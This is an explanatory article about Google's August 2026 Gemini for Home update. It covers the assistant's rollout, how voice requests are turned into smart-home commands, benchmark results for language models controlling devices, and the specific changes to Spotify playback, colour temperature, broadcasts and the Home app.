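# The August 2026 Gemini for Home update and the criticism of features left broken

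## Gemini for Home and the Assistant it replaces

On 20 August 2026 Google announced an update to Gemini for Home, the voice assistant replacing Google Assistant on its smart speakers and smart displays. The update improved spoken requests for playing music on Spotify, setting the colour temperature of lights, and broadcasting a message to the rest of the household. Users replied that more basic things still failed, including alarms, automations and simple questions. A day later, TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’* collected some of their complaints.

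### The speaker, the assistant and the app

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. It waits for a spoken cue, in this case "Hey Google" or "OK Google", and treats the words that follow as a request. A smart display adds a screen, which can show a forecast or a camera picture while the device speaks. Both can control connected devices, such as lamps, plugs, thermostats, locks, blinds and cameras, over a network. A request like "turn on the kitchen lights" therefore depends on the speaker, Google's software and the lamps, which may come from another manufacturer.

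Google is replacing Google Assistant, which has been in people's homes since the first Google Home speaker of 2016, with Gemini for Home. The new software keeps the spoken cue and most of the hardware, but a large language model from Google's Gemini family now interprets requests and chooses the actions. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce likely continuations of it.

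The Google Home app is a separate product, despite the similar names. It runs on phones and on the web, and users can add a lamp there, name it and assign it to a room. Google rebuilt the app in October 2025 around three tabs: one for devices, one for past activity in the home, and one for automations. An automation is a saved rule that runs one or more actions at a set trigger, such as switching on the porch lights at sunset. The app also has a text box named Ask Home, where users can type requests much like those they would speak.

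A person can turn off the same lamp by voice or in the app, and one method can fail while the other works. Google fixes the two separately and lists the fixes under separate headings. The distinction is least clear for automations, because a user may build one in the app and then start it by voice. Several triggers that Google added in early 2026, such as a given humidity level, worked only in the app's manual editor and not yet in Ask Home. Someone who says that "automations don't work" may be describing a problem with any of these parts.

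Google adds to the confusion by using the name Gemini for Home in two senses. In Google's help page *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, the name covers a whole set of functions, including written descriptions of what security cameras record. In the narrower sense, which applies to most of the August complaints, it means only the voice assistant.

### From the announcement to the new speaker

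Google first announced Gemini for Home on 20 August 2025, exactly a year before the update. Kattukaran (2025) wrote the announcement, *Gemini for Home*, as chief product officer for Google Home and Nest, Google's brand for thermostats, cameras and some of its speakers. He said the new assistant would gradually replace Google Assistant on existing speakers and displays, have free and paid versions, and enter early access in October. Early access is Google's label for a release that users opt into before the company declares it finished.

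On 1 October 2025, Google presented the assistant, the redesigned app, new cameras, a new speaker and a subscription, and released the app the same day (Google, 2025). On 7 October, according to Android Authority's *Google starts rolling out Gemini for Home to early access users* (2025), people who had signed up began to receive Ask Home and other Gemini functions in the app. The assistant began to reach speakers and displays on 28 October. Android Authority's *Gemini starts landing on your Google Home smart devices* (2025) gives the start time as 12:30 p.m. Eastern time, for users in the United States only. An early version of Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* confirms the date and adds that the assistant spoke only English at first. Some launch-day coverage, such as The Shortcut's *Your Google smart home speakers are getting Gemini starting today*, wrongly reported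 that the speakers would start changing over immediately, four weeks before they did.

For the months after that, the best guide is the release notes that Google (2026) publishes every couple of weeks. Google warns that some features take time to reach everyone, so a date in the notes marks the start of a change, which may reach a particular home later. It also says that it prepares the notes "with the help of Gemini" and that they may need corrections.

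Google expanded early access abroad slowly at first, then quickly. According to its notes of 17 March 2026, it extended early access to all of Canada and added Canadian French. On 7 April it opened early access in Australia, Japan, New Zealand and 13 European countries, with seven new languages.

In its notes of 5 May, Google announced a move to Gemini 3.1, then its newest model, and described the move as complete. Google advertised better handling of requests with several parts. For example, a user could ask in a single request to add the ingredients of a paella to the shopping list and remove the spices from a pantry list. Existing speakers got the new model without any change of hardware, which is also why a five-year-old speaker can work better or worse from one month to the next.

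Until late May many users had to request access and wait for an invitation. On 27 May Google let all existing users in 19 countries opt in, except those whose homes ran on a business account or included a supervised child's account. Germany became the twentieth country on 2 June, at first by invitation. Later that month Google opened the assistant to children in every supported country, according to Google's notes as reported by Droid Life.

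The last step before the August update was the release of a new speaker. *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini*, by Google product managers Chen and Alexander (2026), announced that pre-orders opened on 17 June and that the speaker would go on sale on 25 June for $99.99. Google had first shown it in October 2025 and promised it for the following spring. TechRepublic's *Google Launches $99 Gemini-Powered Home Speaker* (2026) listed 18 launch countries, which were all the early-access countries except Germany and Mexico.

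The heading above the voice changes in the August notes still read "Early access", as reproduced in *Google Home Gets Big Voice Update With Several Improvements* (Kellen, 2026). That label was odd for a product so widely available, and it affects how much patience Google could fairly ask for. A volunteer who joins a test in its first week expects faults, but by August 2026 nearly anyone in 20 countries with a compatible speaker could join, and Google was selling a speaker in shops with this assistant as its main attraction. Users also could not stay with the old assistant indefinitely. *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (Grush, 2026) reports that Google has since decided to end support for the old assistant on speakers and displays in August 2027.

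### What Google promised

Google justified the change by saying that people should be able to talk to their homes as they talk to each other. Its October 2025 launch post, *Gemini for Home*, described the old way as "rigid, specific commands" and gave examples of what would now be possible, such as "turn off all the lights, except for the office lights". Google said that many users had asked to be able to make requests with exceptions like this, and that "it just works".

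In another example, a user who has forgotten a song's title and artist asks for the song from the film in which oil workers fly into space to blow up an asteroid. The description fits *Armageddon* (1998). The assistant has to identify the film, choose the right song from it, and find that song on a streaming service. A mistake at any step produces the wrong music.

The two examples draw on different knowledge. The film question is about the world at large, where a model trained on text should be strong. The request about the lights needs little general knowledge, but it does need a correct record of which devices in one particular house count as lights and which of those are in the office. Training on text doesn't supply that record, and Google's own notes suggest that it was unreliable at launch. On 2 March 2026, four months after the first speakers changed over, the company listed several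 fixes for requests that could select the wrong lights. For people with more than one home, "Turn off all lights" would now apply only to the home they were in. A lamp that its owner had named "Table Glow" would now count as a light, although the word "light" is not in its name. Requests about a room would no longer include devices that had not been assigned to any room.

Google has used this example more than once. Kattukaran had used a version of it in August 2025, with the bedroom as the exception, and Chen and Alexander used it again in June 2026 with a bedside lamp, so it is fair to call it a standing promise.

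Google also promised help with chores. Users would be able to set a timer for boiling an egg without saying how long, or ask for the ingredients of pad thai to be added to a shopping list. Google said they could ask follow-up questions without repeating the subject, so someone with a blocked dishwasher could report that the filter was fine and ask what to check next. Its claim about automations was stronger. Users would no longer have to "program" the home, because Gemini would create a rule from their description of what they wanted.

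Two remarks in these posts matter more to the later criticism than the showcase features do. Kattukaran wrote that the assistant "offers reliable, hands-free help", and the launch post said that it would simplify the everyday tasks people already did. Users expected this, but T3's *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls* (2026) reported that some of them found it harder than before to set an alarm or turn off a light. They were comparing the new assistant both with the advertising and with the old assistant, which had already been doing those jobs.

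In Google's defence, the launch post also said the company was releasing the assistant early to gather feedback "as we work to perfect the experience". But Google described its examples in the present tense, as things the assistant could do, so a reader would have had trouble telling which ones still needed work.

### What is free and what needs a subscription

The basic assistant costs nothing beyond the speaker. Google charges for additional features through Google Home Premium, a subscription with Standard and Advanced plans that starts at $10 a month. Subscribers to Google AI Pro or Ultra, the company's general AI plans, get it at no extra cost. TechRepublic reported that people who bought the new speaker before 30 September 2026 also received six months of Home Premium.

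The August 2026 version of Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* and the company's wider feature list divide the functions as follows.

| Function | No subscription | Standard plan | Advanced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control of lights and other connected devices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding and playing music and other media | Yes | Yes | Yes |
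| Alarms and timers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calendar, notes, lists and reminders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continued Conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask Home, in the app | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini Live | No | Yes | Yes |
| Help me create, in the app | No | Yes | Yes |
| Searching camera pictures by voice | No | No | Yes |
| Home Brief | No | No | Yes |

Continued Conversation, which reached Gemini for Home in April 2026, keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after an answer so that the user can add something without repeating "Hey Google". Gemini Live is a longer, open-ended conversation that the user starts with "let's chat" and can interrupt at any time. "Help me create" turns a typed description into an automation, which the user can adjust and save. Home Brief is an evening summary of what the household's cameras recorded.

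The free tier includes both launch examples, the lights command with an exception and the request for a song from a film. It also includes alarms and simple questions, two of the three things that users said were still failing in August 2026. Premium adds functions, but Google does not offer subscribers more reliable alarms.

Google charges for creating an automation from a spoken or typed description, but its launch post does not list building the same automation by hand in the app's editor among the paid features. The free assistant therefore never included the easy method that Google advertised in October 2025, describing an automation instead of using menus.

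## How a spoken request becomes an action

To carry out a request such as "turn off all the lights except the office", a shortened form of Google's usual example, the smart speaker has to detect its wake word. Software then has to turn the sound into text and interpret it, and the system has to work out which lamps the text refers to and get a command to them. Finally, the smart speaker confirms the result.

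Google has not published the full design of Gemini for Home. Its developer documentation covers the exchange with device makers in some detail, but only for Google Assistant. It is fairly safe to infer that Gemini for Home still uses the same system, since it controls lamps that people bought to use with Google Assistant. The evidence for the earlier steps comes from a few remarks in Google's release notes and general knowledge of how voice assistants work.

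### From sound to text

While idle, a smart speaker runs a small program that compares incoming sound with the wake word. Errors in this check can make the speaker ignore the user or respond to other sounds, such as the television. After an answer, Continued Conversation lets the user speak again without the wake word, so the software has to determine from the speech itself whether anyone is addressing it. On 21 April 2026, Google said it had improved its detection of "side-talk", household chatter not intended for the assistant.

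Speech recognition then converts the recording to text, although some language models can take in sound directly and Google has not said which method its speakers use. The software can mishear a room's name, and it can also misjudge when the user has finished. Suppose someone says "turn off all the lights" and pauses before adding "except the office". If the recording ends at the pause, the software is left with a valid request to turn off every light in the house. On 2 March and again on 13 April, Google listed fixes for cutting people off. The April fix began to take into account how fast a person talks.

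### Fixed intents and tool calls

Older assistants interpret text by matching it to an intent, a predefined type of request with slots to fill in. "Turn off the kitchen lights" matches an intent for switching devices, with "off", "lights" and "kitchen" in the slots. In its documentation for manufacturers, Google still describes a device's type as a way to "let Assistant know what grammar should be used with your device". A grammar here is a set of phrasings the software accepts.

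The office request fits that scheme badly. If the intent has slots for an action, a kind of device and a room, then "off", "lights" and "office" fill all three, and there is no slot for "except". Depending on how the developers wrote the rules, the assistant either fails to act or ignores the extra word and switches off the office lights, the opposite of what the user wanted. Developers can add a slot for exceptions, but they then need to cover "leave the office on" and "everything but the office" too, and do the same for blinds and speakers.

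A language model instead receives the text together with descriptions of the tools it may use, and writes a tool call. According to Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, a guide for outside developers, the model determines when to call a function and supplies the values. The guide suggests controlling smart home devices as one use. Google's *Function calling tutorial* uses the example of a function named set_light_values, which takes a brightness from 0 to 100 and a colour temperature. A sample request from Google sets the brightness to 50 and the colour temperature to "daylight". The model only writes the instruction, and the developer's own program determines whether and when to carry it out.

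The imaginary system in that tutorial has only one light, so nobody has to name a room. For the office request, a tool call might contain the action "off", the device type "light" and an excluded room, "office". This format is an illustration, because Google has not published the tools that Gemini for Home uses. But Google came close to confirming the general method in April, when it wrote that Gemini uses clues from context to "choose the right action" among controlling a device, playing media and setting an alarm.

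This method handles loose wording because the model was trained on many ways of expressing an exception and can map them all to the same call. It also handles compound requests, since one sentence can produce several calls. In its notes of 27 May, Google suggested using a single command to lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a 20-minute timer and play a podcast. A system that matches each sentence to one intent would need a way to split that request into four.

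The drawback is that identical requests can have different results. A fixed matcher returns the same intent whenever it receives the same text. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of its output, and systems commonly choose among the likely pieces with some randomness. If a plausible but wrong call has a 3% chance of being chosen, the same request will go wrong about once in 33 attempts, even if nothing in the house has changed. Developers can remove most of the randomness, but the model's input usually also includes earlier parts of the conversation, so the same words may still produce a different result.

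Gemini can also misread the context of a request. A user who follows the office request with "and the hall" may want to turn off the hall lights or add the hall to the exceptions. On 28 April Google said that Gemini had become better at telling a follow-up from a separate command. Gemini may also choose the wrong tool. "Party time" could be a request for music or the name of a saved automation, and Google said in March that Gemini would start the automation more reliably.

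Google knew about this weakness before the launch. Gizmodo reported from a briefing on the new products that a language model might not be ideal for switching lights on and off, because chatbots tend to overthink. At the briefing, Kattukaran said that simple commands have to "work 10 out of 10".

### Finding the right lights

Interpreting a request produces a description, such as "all lights except those in the office". To turn that description into a list of particular devices, Google uses a database called Home Graph, which it describes as a logical map of the home. The top level of the map is a structure, meaning a building, which contains rooms and devices. Each device has a label such as "Bedroom Lamp", a type such as lamp or camera, and traits (capabilities) such as adjustable brightness. A device can belong to at most one room.

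On this map, the office request covers every light in the building except those in the office. If the owner never assigned the desk lamp to a room, it doesn't count as an office light, so it goes off. An ordinary bedroom lamp on a smart plug may stay on because the map lists a plug there, not a light. "Office" can also be ambiguous because it could mean a room or a separate structure. Google gives a home and an office as examples of structures, and a user may have both.

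The map depends on information from manufacturers. According to Google's *Intents*, a user who connects a brand of lamps in the Google Home app authorises Google to contact that brand's servers. Google then sends the servers a SYNC message, and they return a list of the user's devices and what each can do. The manufacturer can ask Google to repeat the exchange when something changes. If it does not, a lamp that the user has since added or renamed in the manufacturer's app may be missing from Google's list or keep its old name, and to the user it looks as if the assistant has misunderstood the request.

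### Sending the command and confirming it

Google then sends the manufacturer's servers an EXECUTE message with the action and the devices. (The developer documentation also calls these messages "intents", although they pass between computers after the assistant has interpreted the request.) One message can address several devices and give them different commands, according to *クエリを実行して実行する*, a Japanese version of Google's developer guide. A house with lamps from three brands presumably needs at least three messages, and one of them can fail while the others succeed.

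Some commands take a shorter route. Tech Monitor described a Google toolkit that lets a manufacturer install a small program on the speaker, which then sends commands straight to a device over the home network. On either route, an unplugged lamp, a failed connection or an expired authorisation can stop a correct command at this point.

The manufacturer's reply must include the new state of each device, and the speaker's confirmation should be based on that reply. Google also encourages manufacturers to report changes made without the assistant, such as when someone uses a wall switch. If they don't, Google can request the current state with a QUERY message, for example when a user asks which kitchen lights are on. A wrong or outdated report can therefore lead to a false answer about a lamp that is working properly. Google says the assistant may ask for a PIN before risky actions such as unlocking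 a front door.

Confirmation also lets the user catch an error. In March 2026 Google shortened its spoken replies but kept the important detail, so the speaker says "Alarm set for 9 AM" and someone who had asked for 9 p.m. can correct it immediately. "All done" after the office request would be much less useful to someone outside the office.

### When the assistant says that it cannot

A fixed-intent assistant typically apologises when it finds no match for a request. A language model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, and can do so without trying the tool. A fluent, polite reply such as "I can't control lights" may therefore be false.

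On 27 May 2026 Google wrote that it had reduced cases where Gemini for Home "mistakenly claims it cannot perform a supported task". Its examples were playing music and controlling lights, which are two of the basic jobs of a smart speaker. Google published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how common the fault was or how much of it remained. Google described similar errors in earlier notes. In November 2025 Gemini had wrongly told users that it could not find recent news, and in April 2026 Google fixed several problems in which Gemini might have said that an existing list or note did not exist.

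Android Authority's *Google swears that fixes are on the way for these Home glitches* (2026) describes the best-documented single case, in which a Reddit user asked a Nest Hub, one of Google's smart displays, what a word meant. Gemini replied that it could only translate words, not define them. Google called this a bug, said it was working on a fix for "this and similar issues", and advised users to say "stop" to get out of the loop. That advice suggests that the assistant was stuck in some kind of translation mode, with instructions that covered nothing else, but this is a guess because Google did not explain the cause.

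A model instructed never to refuse may operate the wrong device when a request is impossible. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models on written requests in 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. Some requests were valid. Others named a device or function that did not exist, and the correct response to those was an error message.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 79% of impossible single-device requests but carried out only 47% of valid ones. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 39% of the impossible requests and carried out 71% of the valid ones. In one case, a user asked for the bedroom light at 50% brightness, and GPT-4o wrongly rejected the request because the light was off. Wrong rejections like this made up about 28% of the errors the researchers analyzed.

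Changing the instructions can reduce this trade-off, though. When Li and colleagues added four worked examples, GPT-4o improved on both measures, correctly handling 87% of the impossible requests and 74% of the valid ones. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test. The result is relevant to Google's bug because it suggests that a company can reduce false refusals by rewording a model's instructions, without building a new model.

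### How small error rates add up

A request succeeds only if every step does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the five steps from the wake word to the command each work 98% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that all five work is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98^5 ≈ 0.90.

A household that makes 20 requests a day would then see about two failures a day. The chance of ten successes in a row, Kattukaran's "10 out of 10", would be about 36%. To raise that to 95%, each step would have to work 99.9% of the time.

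Google Assistant needed much the same chain, so the arithmetic alone doesn't count against the new assistant. It does show that people can notice even a small change. If the success rate for interpretation fell from 98% to 95% and everything else stayed the same, the household would have about two and a half failures a day, or roughly one extra every two days.

Real failures are less evenly spread than this. A lamp listed in the wrong room on Google's map of the home will go wrong every time, so one family may have the same fault daily while its neighbours have none. Software can also detect an error and try again, which raises the success rate above what simple multiplication would give.

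### What tests of language models have found

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, is the most relevant test because it included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash. Google moved Gemini for Home to Gemini 3.1 in May 2026 but did not specify the version in its notes. The researchers gave 13 models 1,100 written tasks in simulated homes. In the setting closest to real use, a model started with a list of rooms and devices and had to call tools to look up details and operate devices. For tasks that changed a device, the simulator checked its final state and failed any run that altered a device it should have left alone.

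The office request is a task that involves several devices. Some tasks of this kind were harder, such as turning off the lights everywhere except in rooms where a sensor had detected activity. The percentages below are success rates in that setting. The small homes averaged about 5 or 6 devices, the medium homes averaged 35, and the large home had 135.

| Model and type of task | Small homes | Medium homes | Large home |
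|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single command | 96% | 91% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, several devices | 95% | 73% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, scheduled or triggered action | 69% | 60% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, single command | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, several devices | 86% | 63% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, scheduled or triggered action | 56% | 49% | 30% |

Both models handled single commands fairly well in homes of any size. Requests for several devices were much less reliable in the larger homes, so a request with an exception that works in a demonstration flat may fail in a large house with many lamps. Some of the samples are small (the large home had only 30 single commands), so a difference of two or three points means little.

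These results do not measure Gemini for Home. The researchers wrote their own instructions and tools, and they did not test spoken requests in a noisy kitchen. Google may have tuned its product to do better, and newer models have come out since. We also can't tell from a success rate across many different tasks whether the same task would succeed twice in a row.

*SMH-Bench* gives an example of how much can go wrong with a one-sentence request. A user asks for all the kitchen lights that are off to come on at 70% brightness. The model makes thirteen calls: one to find the four lights, four to look up their current states and commands, and eight to switch on each light and set its brightness. One of the four is a combined fan and light that needs a different command, because a plain "turn on" would not switch on the light. Nearly half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's classified errors in this setting were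 tool calls with a missing or empty value. In one case, a model picked the right water heater and the right command but left out the temperature and the quantity of water, so the simulator rejected the call.

The model can use such a rejection to correct its call and try again. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 600 tasks in a simulator based on Matter, an industry standard for communication between smart home devices. In a closer analysis of four of the models, more than 40% of the successful runs on explicit device commands included an invalid call that the model then corrected. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 76% of the feasible explicit commands, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed 86%. GPT-5.1's extra reasoning made it slower, with an average of 79 seconds on these commands against 23 for the older GPT-4.1, and both are long waits for a request as simple as turning on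 a lamp.

The models did worse on scheduled actions. On requests such as turning off the lights and the humidifier in ten minutes, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 44% of the time and GPT-5.1 60%. Seo and colleagues attribute part of the gap to missing feedback. When a model sends a command for immediate use, the simulator reports at once if the command is invalid. When the model schedules a command, the simulator confirms only that it has stored the plan, much as real smart home systems do, and any mistake appears after the conversation has ended. In another experiment, the researchers had the system report such failures to the model as soon as they happened, and the model then recovered in 55% to 67% of cases. Without those reports, and with only an instruction to check its own work, it recovered in at most 18.5% of cases when an action had to follow the end of an appliance's cycle, and never when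 two appliances had to run in coordination.

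## What the August 2026 update changed for Spotify, lights and broadcasts

Google's notes of 20 August, which Droid Life reproduced, listed ten changes, three to the voice assistant and seven to the Google Home app. Users replied with complaints about alarms, automations and general questions, none of which the changes addressed. Google had made some improvements to alarms and timers in a release two weeks earlier, which Android Authority's *Google Home kicks off August with big app updates* (2026) describes.

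### Spotify requests

Google said it had improved how the assistant recognises the songs, artists and playlists that people request on Spotify. Users could already ask for a song or playlist by name, but the speaker sometimes played something else. The update was meant to fix this without requiring users to learn new wording.

Playlists are harder to find than songs. A song has a fixed title and a known artist, but people name their own playlists, often with ordinary words. "Workout" might be a list the speaker's owner made, one of many public playlists, or a song title. The assistant has to hear the name correctly and then search the right collection.

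The August entry was at least Google's fourth in under six months about playing the right music. On 2 March Google said that newly released songs would play more reliably. On 13 April it said that Gemini was better at identifying personal playlists, even when the user got the name slightly wrong or the room was noisy, and that it had reduced "incorrect artist" errors. In June it announced faster Spotify playback and better accuracy in playing or shuffling playlists, according to Droid Life.

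Google promised "higher success" but gave no success rate for before or after the change, so it is impossible to say how much the results improved. The press had no figures either. TechRadar's *A new Gemini for Home update is rolling out* claims that Gemini struggled with certain playlists "more often than not", but cites no count or test.

Google was still receiving complaints about Spotify playlists after it had announced better playlist recognition, which suggests that the update may not have fully fixed the problem. On 26 August, six days after the update, Google's community account told Reddit users that it had fixed a bug that played the wrong playlists. One owner of a Nest Mini, a small Google speaker, had complained that requests for a particular Spotify playlist had been producing unrelated music for months. Android Authority's *Google says it fixed the playlist bug driving Home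 users crazy* (2026) reports that Google explained neither the cause nor the fix. The fix may have been a late part of the same work or a repair to a separate fault.

The assistant can also mistake an ordinary command for a music request. 9to5Google's *Google Home update lets you set light color temperature* describes random songs starting at an uncomfortable volume after such mix-ups and expresses hope that the update will make them rarer, though Google did not promise that. Better recognition of artists' names helps once the assistant has decided to play music, but this error happens earlier, when it chooses among music, lights and everything else.

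### The Personal Results setting

Google's example for the Spotify change was "play my Liked songs on Spotify". Liked songs are the tracks a user has saved in Spotify. Google marked the example with an asterisk, but the footnote is missing from Droid Life's copy. According to Android Authority's *Gemini for Home sharpens Spotify control, lighting tweaks, and message broadcasts* (2026), users must turn on Personal Results to play their Liked songs or personal playlists.

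Personal Results controls whether a shared speaker or display can give out one person's private information. According to Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays*, it covers Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Photos, private YouTube playlists, and the user's YouTube Music library. Users turn it on in the Google Home app by tapping their profile picture, then "Home settings", "Gemini for Home voice assistant", and "Personal results". The setting initially applies to the whole home, but users can switch it off for individual devices, such as a speaker in a guest room.

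Personal Results works with Voice Match, which lets the assistant recognise who is speaking. In a shared household, "my Liked songs" means something different for each person. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* explains that each person can have their own default music service and reach their own saved songs and playlists. With both settings on, the assistant withholds personal results from a voice it does not recognise. With Personal Results on and Voice Match off, anyone in the room can get them, including the calendar and email, so someone who only wants to hear a playlist gives up a fair amount of privacy.

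Turning off Voice Match also turns off Personal Results, although the user can turn Personal Results back on separately. Someone who disables Voice Match for privacy reasons could therefore lose access to their Liked songs without realising why.

Google's instructions conflict on this point, however. On its Personal Results page, Google says the setting does not affect what outside services such as Spotify and Pandora offer through the assistant, but the August footnote lists the same setting as a requirement for a Spotify feature. Google may have changed how Spotify requests work without updating the older page, or the statement on that page may be narrower than it seems. If Liked songs will not play, it is still worth checking the setting, because the footnote was written specifically for this feature.

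### Colour temperature by voice

The lighting change lets a user name an exact shade of white. Google's example was "Hey Google, make the living room lights 2700 kelvins."

Lighting makers describe the colour of light in kelvins, a unit of temperature, because a hot object's colour depends on how hot it is. An ideal glowing object looks orange at about 2,000 kelvins, close to white at 5,000 or 6,000, and bluish above that. The filament of an old-fashioned light bulb runs at roughly 2,700 kelvins, so people who want its yellowish light ask for that number. An LED lamp imitates the colour without getting nearly as hot. Confusingly, people call the low end of the scale "warm" and the high end "cool".

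Google's *Smart Home ColorSetting Trait Schema*, a page for manufacturers, attaches names to some of these values:

| Colour temperature | Google's name |
|---|---|
| 2,000 K | Candle Light |
| 2,500 K | Ultra Warm White |
| 3,000 K | Soft White |
| 4,000 K | Cool White |
| 5,000 K | Day Light |
| 7,000 K | Cloudy Day Light |
| 9,000 K | Blue Sky |

When a user asks for "warm white", Google converts the name to 3,000 kelvins and puts that number in the command it sends to the lamp's manufacturer. Saying a number instead skips the conversion and lets the user choose color temperatures between the named ones.

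Android Authority presented setting an exact colour temperature by voice as a new ability. 9to5Google wrote that users had always been able to do this in the app, but not easily by voice. Google's heading, "Better control", could mean either a new function or a more reliable one. The older Google Assistant seems to have had the ability already. In November 2025, Google's page for manufacturers included "can you adjust my lights color to 4000 kelvins" among its sample requests in English, with similar ones in German, Japanese and other languages. In the Google forum thread *Questions About Adjusting Light Color Temperature via Google Home Voice Commands*, chris63 asked which requests Google Assistant accepted, and a contributor with the title "Solutions Expert" answered that a kelvin value would work and was the most precise method.

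Together, the two sources make it likely that the August change made Gemini for Home dependable at something Google Assistant could already do, though neither source is a test and documentation can be wrong about what a product does in practice. Google has not said how often Gemini failed at such requests before August. It says Gemini has understood looser descriptions since 31 March, so that a user could ask for "the color of the ocean" or the colour of a sports team and get a suitable hue.

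In August Google announced nothing for relative requests such as "warmer" or "cooler" light, so someone who does not know the kelvin scale still has to use a name or guess a number. chris63 had tried "set light warmer" with Google Assistant, which did not recognize the command. The forum expert explained that the assistant associated "warmer" with thermostats. The word is still ambiguous for a language model, because "make the living room a little warmer", a command Google suggested in May 2026, could refer to the heating or the lamps.

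### From kelvins to mireds

Many lamps do not store colour temperature in kelvins. SmartThings' *Color Temperature*, part of the developer documentation for Samsung's smart home system, shows that lamps using Zigbee, a common wireless standard, keep it as a whole number of mireds. Lamps that use Matter do the same. Espressif's *MatterColorTemperatureLight*, a guide from a company that makes chips for connected devices, gives the definition:

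mireds = 1,000,000 ÷ kelvins

For Google's example, the conversion is

1,000,000 ÷ 2,700 ≈ 370.4,

which software rounds to 370. Because the kelvin value is in the denominator, the scale runs the other way, and a higher number of mireds means a warmer light. The unit is useful because equal steps in mireds look roughly equal to the eye, while equal steps in kelvins do not. Going from 2,700 to 3,000 kelvins is a change of 37 mireds, which most people would notice if they saw the two side by side. Going from 6,200 to 6,500, also 300 kelvins, is a change of only about 7.

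Rounding to whole mireds limits precision. A lamp set to 370 mireds is at about 2,703 kelvins, and the next setting, 371, is about 2,695. Near 6,500 kelvins, the settings are more than 40 kelvins apart. So 9to5Google's description of control "down to the kelvin" is not literally true for these lamps, though nobody would see the difference.

The lamp's range matters more. Each manufacturer tells Google the lowest and highest values that a lamp supports, so Google could detect a request outside that range. Google did not say in August what the assistant does with such a request. It could refuse, choose the nearest supported value, or pass the number on for the manufacturer to handle.

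Espressif's software accepts colour temperatures from 100 to 500 mireds (10,000 to 2,000 kelvins) and changes any value outside that range to the nearer limit. A lamp told to go to 1,500 kelvins, or 667 mireds, would therefore glow at 2,000 kelvins. This applies only to lamps built on this code, and another maker's lamp might return an error. Some lamps support colours but not colour temperature, and Google did not say whether the new request works with those.

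### Broadcasts in one step or two

The established way to send a broadcast is to say a single sentence, such as "Hey Google, broadcast dinner is ready". Google also accepts "shout", "tell everyone" and "announce" in place of "broadcast". In English, users can send the message to one room or device by naming that room or device first. Guests can also send broadcasts.

Users could already broadcast messages, but since August they can also say "OK Google, broadcast message" and give the message afterwards as a separate command. This should help people who start speaking before they have decided what to say, since a pause after "broadcast" no longer has to spoil the request.

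Several news outlets wrongly implied that users could no longer broadcast a message with a single sentence. 9to5Google wrote that broadcasts "will now be a two-step process", TechRadar and T3 described the change in much the same way, and ChannelNews' *Google’s Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* (2026) reported that Gemini was now separating the process into two steps. The one-sentence form still works, as Google wrote in its notes, "Now it works both ways." ChannelNews also reported that Google said the change would reduce misunderstandings, but in the notes Google said only that broadcasting would be easier.

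Android Authority made a different mistake, reporting that a user could broadcast a message and then follow up with a reply in a separate command. In Google's description, the second command is the message itself. Replying is a separate function for the person who hears the broadcast, who says "reply" followed by an answer, or "send a reply". Google plays the reply only on the device that sent the original message.

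The two-step form has a weakness of its own. In "broadcast dinner is ready", the first word marks the rest as a message to send. When the message comes separately, the software has to carry over the earlier command so that it passes on the next sentence instead of answering it. Gemini had recently failed at a very similar task. In July 2026 a Reddit user reported that it was replying to broadcast messages instead of sending them, so that "Time for dinner" got the answer "I don't eat". Android Authority's *Google is fixing a frustrating Gemini bug affecting Google Home Broadcasts* (2026) quotes Google as saying it was working on a fix. The August notes don't mention this bug.

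Google also did not say how long the assistant waits for the message, whether the user must repeat "OK Google" before it, or whether the two-step form can address a single room. It did not promise faster delivery in August. In November, Google said that broadcasts should start playing sooner, according to *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026).

### Changes to the Google Home app

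Of the seven changes to the app, two added something and five corrected or improved what was already there.

| Change | Where it applies | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Separate controls for unlocking and unlatching a door | Compatible European-style locks | New |
| Alert when a subscription payment fails | Google Home Premium | New |
| The user's preferred temperature unit everywhere | App, voice commands and Nest devices | Repair |
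| Half-degree Fahrenheit settings shown correctly | iOS | Repair |
| Fewer camera-related crashes | iOS | Repair |
| Controls stay visible when a camera is offline | iOS | Repair |
| Live video no longer stuck at 360p | Android | Repair |

The lock control matters because many European doors have both a bolt and a spring latch, and some have a fixed knob on the outside instead of a handle. Nuki, a smart lock maker, explains that after withdrawing the bolt, the lock must also pull back the latch before anyone can push such a door open. With separate controls, a user can unlock the door for someone who has a key while the latch keeps it closed. The app now also shows the state of both parts, for example as "Unlocked and latched". Only some smart locks can operate the two parts independently, according to Android Authority's *Google Home now works better with a wider range of smart locks* (2026).

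The Fahrenheit fault affected iPhone users who set a thermostat to a value such as 76.5°F and saw it rounded down to a whole number. Google did not say whether the heating followed the chosen temperature or the displayed one. The Android camera fault, which left the picture stuck at 360p, was easier to notice. A 360p picture has about a ninth as many pixels as full high definition (1080p), which can make it hard to recognise a face at the door.

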